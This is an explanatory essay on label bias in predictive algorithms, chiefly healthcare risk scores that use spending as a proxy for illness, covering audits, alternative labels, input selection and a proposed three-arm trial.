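In this example, an 84% cut requires a weight of about 0.8 on health in the label. A buyer might still want to give cost some weight, because a health system with risk-based contracts loses money when patients need expensive care.

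The 84% was calculated from scores on past records, so it is not evidence that any patient received more help. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues were starting an unpaid collaboration with the manufacturer to build a better predictor of health, which they hoped the company would include in a later version. PBS reported at the time that Optum was working with them. There seems to be no public account of what happened next, including whether Optum released the new label or any hospital adopted it. The outcome of the New York regulators' inquiry does not seem to be public either.

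Later descriptions can give the impression that the problem is solved. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) notes that the researchers then developed a corrected algorithm that was much fairer and more accurate. This summarizes the experiment reasonably well, but a reader could easily conclude that hospitals now use the corrected version.

### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

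Mullainathan and Obermeyer argue that the same mistake can occur wherever an organisation wants to predict one thing, such as need, but trains a model on a mismeasured proxy. The model reproduces the mismeasurement, and a national score can spread it to millions of people, far more than a single doctor who underestimates some patients' needs could affect.

Better data will not necessarily help. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) contrast cost scores with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Pulse oximeters measure the right thing but work less well on Black patients, probably because developers relied mostly on data from White patients. More diverse data could fix that, but it would not fix a cost score that already predicts cost accurately for both groups. In their work with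 dozens of organisations, they found that choosing the wrong target was by far the more common problem. The table gives four of their examples.

| Use | What staff want to know | What the tool measures or predicts | Why the two differ between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Who needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources a patient is likely to use | Resource use varies by race and insurance |
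| Discharge planning | Who can live at home without help | Mobility and daily activities | Poor mobility is harder to manage on a low income |
| Clinic scheduling | Who will choose to miss an appointment | Any missed appointment | Some patients have more trouble getting there |
| Preventive care | Who will develop a disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding varies by doctor, hospital and insurance |

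The philosopher Eran Tal argues that developers need to change how they evaluate and report accuracy, because doctors and designers often have different outcomes in mind, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. A doctor who reads that a score is accurate learns very little about illness if the developer tested it against medical spending.

Another response is to keep the label and force the model to satisfy a mathematical definition of fairness. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) argue in *Designing equitable algorithms* that popular fairness constraints often make outcomes worse for marginalised groups and can leave every group worse off. The manufacturer made its repair without such a constraint.

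### How a label audit works

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues recommend four steps.

1. List every algorithm in use and put a senior person in charge of the list. They count any number that informs a decision, including scores from simple checklists.
2. Write down what each algorithm should predict and what it does predict, then test the difference. Staff may not know what their tool predicts. In the playbook's example, a team calls its software a "risk engine", and the auditor has to read the developer's marketing material to learn that it predicts a year of spending.
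3. Retrain the model on a label closer to the target and repeat the test. If that is impossible, collect new data or stop using the tool.
4. Repeat the audit regularly, and give staff a safe way to report concerns.

For the test in step 2, the auditor sorts patients by score, divides them into equal bins, and plots each group's average need in each bin. Mullainathan (2021) states in a set of slides that patients with the same score should have the same needs, because they get the same treatment. If one group's line is higher, its members have to be sicker to get the same help. An organisation without data on race can estimate it from surnames and addresses, though this works better for comparing groups than for classifying individuals.

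The auditor has to decide what "need" means before drawing the chart. For the triage tool, emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would least want to miss, and a research team translated the list into diagnoses, test results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The existing tool was much better at identifying critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

No automated check could have chosen that list. People may therefore do more good by reviewing the label once than by reviewing thousands of individual scores, because a label audit lets them look for bias in the label itself, which a case reviewer cannot see.

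Some developers have begun to use such tests. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm that sells risk models, tested its own models using the definition of bias from the Impact Pro study. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. However, a developer who believes that cost is a good measure of need could honestly answer yes, so a chart is stronger evidence than an answer on a checklist.

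An audit can also be wrong if its own measure of need is biased. Fawkes and colleagues developed a method for checking how much this matters. The auditor assumes a certain amount of error in the label and calculates the range of results that a fairness test could give. For many common tests, realistic errors made the range so wide that the original result meant little. Tests of whether people with the same prediction have the same outcome, such as the playbook's chart, were the most fragile. An auditor should therefore repeat the chart with several measures of need.

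### Diagnoses are proxies too

The most serious objection to a health label is that diagnoses, like bills, understate illness in people with less access to care.

Suppose doctors have diagnosed 90% of the conditions in group A and 80% of those in group B. A programme that admits anyone with 4.5 diagnosed conditions in effect requires

- 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.0 real conditions in group A
- 4.5 / 0.8 = 5.6 real conditions in group B

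The gap of 0.6 is smaller than the 1.5 produced by the cost label in the earlier example, but an audit that counts diagnosed conditions will find no gap. The manufacturer's 84% may also overstate how much of the true bias the repair removed, because the company measured success in recorded conditions.

Good evidence shows that doctors miss illness more often in some groups than in others. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, Philip and Ozkaya (2024) studied patients in Florida. They could identify missed strokes because later evidence often reveals them. Doctors missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in other patients, mostly because they tested Black patients less. A model trained on the first diagnosis would learn that the patients whose strokes were missed had not had strokes.

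Other conditions go unrecorded because patients do not notice them. Some heart attacks cause only mild tiredness, and if no doctor diagnoses them, they never enter the records used to train models, as Discover Magazine's *How bias can creep into health care algorithms and data* explains.

A model can also learn to predict who gets diagnosed instead of who gets ill. The bias checklist describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. None has much to do with strokes, but all are more common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly, and that algorithms can magnify the errors.

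The objection shows that a diagnosis label is incomplete, but not that it is as bad as a cost label. The comparison depends on how unequally each label understates need across groups, and Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues judge that diagnoses are much less biased than costs. They acknowledge that diagnoses and test results both miss people who never come in for care.

### Test results and patients' reports

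Test results can still make useful labels if developers account for the people who never had the test. One of the playbook's partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with diabetes whose blood sugar was high. A common approach is to train a model on all patients and treat those with no result as having low blood sugar. This would hide the people who had never managed to see a doctor.

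The partner instead trained its model only on patients with a test result, then used it to score everyone. It planned to send home-testing kits to the highest-risk patients who had never had a test. In preliminary results, the model was finding a disproportionate number of patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods. The method assumes that tested and untested people with similar records have similar blood sugar. That may be false, but results from the kits can check it, at least for people who use them.

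In MPOG's *Diagnosing Physician Error* slides, Ziad Obermeyer recommends test results as labels for heart attacks too. A model can learn to predict whether a scan of the arteries will find a blockage rather than what a doctor would conclude. He calls this label "good (but not perfect)", and doctors still choose who gets the scan.

Sometimes the best evidence is the patient's own report. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but the standard grade misses causes of pain that affect underserved patients. Emma Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays. In *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan compares this example with the cost score to show how much the choice of label matters. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite the knee pain study as evidence that a label closer to the target can make predictions fairer and more accurate.

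Patients' reports also have weaknesses. Someone has to ask for them in a language the patient speaks, and people may describe the same pain differently. If patients learn that a higher pain rating gets them treated sooner, some will exaggerate. But these errors differ from those in bills and laboratory results, so a disparity that appears in all three is much harder to attribute to measurement error.

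### When more inputs make a score worse

An organisation that cannot get a better label can still choose its inputs more carefully. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain why adding every available input can make the scores worse when the label is biased. Developers usually add them all, expecting the useless ones to have no effect.

Suppose two people have three past arrests each. Police catch 75% of offences where the first person lives and 50% where the second lives, so three arrests suggest four offences by the first person and six by the second. Suppose also that each person's offending next year will be halfway between their past level and a general average of two offences.

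| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 3 | 3 |
| Likely past offences | 4 | 6 |
| Expected offences next year | 3 | 4 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.25 | 2 |

A model that uses only their arrest records gives both people the same score. If it also uses their addresses, it gives the first person a higher score, which is correct as a prediction of arrests but wrong as a prediction of crime.

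Their theorem covers any added input. In simplified notation, the change in the model's average squared error on the target is

V − 2C

where V is the variance of the adjustments that the new input makes to predictions for people who are otherwise alike, and C is the covariance between those adjustments and the target. If the label differs from the target only by random noise, C equals V and the error falls by V. If the adjustments are unrelated to the target, C is zero and the error rises by V. If they go in the wrong direction, C is negative and the error rises by more.

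Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 real felony arrests in a large US county, but simulated the offending because nobody had recorded it. Adding the neighbourhood made predictions of crime worse when they assumed that, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those from heavily policed areas offended less. It improved predictions when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the other direction.

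In the hospital example from Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, a model with 128 inputs found more of the sickest patients than one with 150. Removing the 22 extra inputs takes almost no effort. The researchers suggest that developers decide which inputs to remove by measuring the target directly for a small group of people, even one too small to train a model. If that is impossible, developers can simulate the target under a range of assumptions and see whether the choice of inputs changes.

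### Labels from experts who agree

Another way to improve a label is to add expert judgement. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using experts' decisions as the label where experts decide consistently, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. Guerdan and colleagues list this approach among methods for combining human and machine judgement.

Child welfare shows why changing the label might help. Suppose nearly every screener would investigate a report of a toddler left alone overnight, but the family then gets help and the child never enters foster care. A model that predicts removal will treat the case as low-risk. If the label instead records that screeners consistently saw danger, the model can learn to flag similar reports. One worker usually decides each case, so researchers have to infer consistency from how different workers treat similar cases.

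But experts can agree and still be wrong. If most doctors underestimate the pain of the same group of patients, their decisions will look consistent, and the method will add their shared prejudice to the label. In his slides, Obermeyer warns more generally that human labels can replicate doctors' errors and even scale them up.

Using expert decisions as the label looks more promising in some places than in others. In Allegheny County, screeners' decisions had a much smaller racial gap than their tool's scores. Doctors in the US care programme enrolled patients who were no sicker than patients picked at random from those with the same scores, so their decisions would make a poor label for illness. Before using expert decisions, an organisation should compare them, separately for each group, with a measure the experts do not control, such as hospital records of injuries.

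### Changes to the review

Asking reviewers to record a judgement before they see the score would show what they would have decided alone and how much weight they give the score, but it may not improve their decisions. The two Colorado child welfare studies suggest that reviewers may make less use of a score they see after forming a view. That would protect good judgement from a bad score, but could also lead reviewers to underuse a good score. Recording a judgement first also takes extra time in every case, and a doctor with little information in a patient's file may write down the same underestimate as the score.

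A hospital could tell doctors that patients with few outpatient visits are usually sicker than their scores suggest, and by how much. No trial seems to have tested a message this specific, and general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Doctors might overcorrect, and a message about race could encourage them to judge patients by their race.

A hospital that knows the size of the error could usually correct the score directly, which would be more consistent than asking hundreds of doctors to adjust for it in their heads. Telling doctors about the error makes most sense when an outside company controls the score and will not change it.

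**Reviewing random cases below the threshold** is the only one of these changes that reaches patients whom the score has left out entirely. Suppose that 4% of the unselected patients in group A and 8% in group B are ill enough for the programme. A random sample of 1,000 from each group would find about 40 and 80 such patients, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At 20 minutes a file, reviewing all 2,000 would take one person about four months. The review would directly help only the 120 or so patients it found, so its main value is revealing the bias. Medicare's inspector general used a random sample to estimate how many denials were wrong, but no trial seems to have tested whether such sampling makes later decisions fairer.

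**Dropping targets for agreement with the score.** A target like naviHealth's leaves reviewers almost no room to correct label bias, although no trial has tested removing one. Without a target, decisions would be less consistent, and inconsistency was already a problem among the practices at Partners HealthCare and the judges in Kentucky. An organisation could instead judge reviewers on how well their decisions match independent examinations of a few randomly chosen patients.

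**Logging overrides by group.** Researchers used Penn Medicine's records of score adjustments to compare how clinicians treated Black and White patients. The software should automatically record agreements as well as overrides, because staff who have to write a report may avoid overriding. Someone also has to examine the totals for the whole organisation, because a gap between groups can arise even if each reviewer treats both groups alike. Logging is inexpensive, but no trial seems to have tested whether it changes decisions, and the log cannot show which overrides were right.

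### A trial with three arms

A health system could find out which remedy works by randomly assigning patients to three groups, with the same number of programme places for each.

1. The spending score alone decides who gets a place.
2. Reviewers see the spending score and decide.
3. A score trained to predict illness decides alone.

The researchers would then measure need in a way that depends on neither bills nor existing diagnoses. Nurses could visit patients at home, take blood samples, measure blood pressure, and ask about symptoms and daily activities. They should not know a patient's score or whether the patient got a place in the programme. They would need to visit both accepted and rejected patients before the programme began to affect anyone's health.

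The table gives invented results for patients whom the nurses found to have high need, with equal numbers in groups A and B.

| Who decided | High-need patients in A given a place | High-need patients in B given a place | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending score alone | 60% | 30% | 30 |
| Spending score with reviewers | 60% | 35% | 25 |
| Illness score alone | 50% | 48% | 2 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that adding reviewers to the biased score closes 5 of the 30 points here, and comparing the first and third shows that changing the label closes 28. The health system could compare the second and third rows to see which remedy is better, then weigh the difference against the cost of the reviewers' time.

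The researchers should also report how many high-need patients got a place overall, because the gap alone could mislead. If reviewers had given places to 45% of high-need patients in A and 35% in B, they would have cut the gap to 10 points, but partly by turning away high-need patients from A.

To have a good chance of detecting a 10-point change in the gap, such a trial would need roughly 800 high-need patients from each group in each arm, or 4,800 in total. If one patient in 20 has high need, finding that many by visiting people at random would take 96,000 visits. The researchers could cut this number by visiting most of the patients whom either score or a doctor ranked highly, and a smaller random sample of everyone else.

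A cheaper version would use one set of patients instead of separate groups. The researchers could compute whom each score would choose, ask reviewers to decide on the same patients, and compare all three sets of choices with one round of home visits. This design would also suit insurance denials, where US rules often require a professional to decide and an arm run by the score alone could be illegal. It would not show whether patients ended up healthier, but random assignment could if the researchers tracked everyone's hospital admissions and deaths for a year or two. Those results would also help settle whether doctors who pass over the sickest patients are choosing people who benefit more.

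A fourth arm, in which reviewers see the illness score, would show whether the two remedies work better together. Reviewers might add knowledge of a patient's home life that no label captures, or bring back some of the bias that the new label removed.
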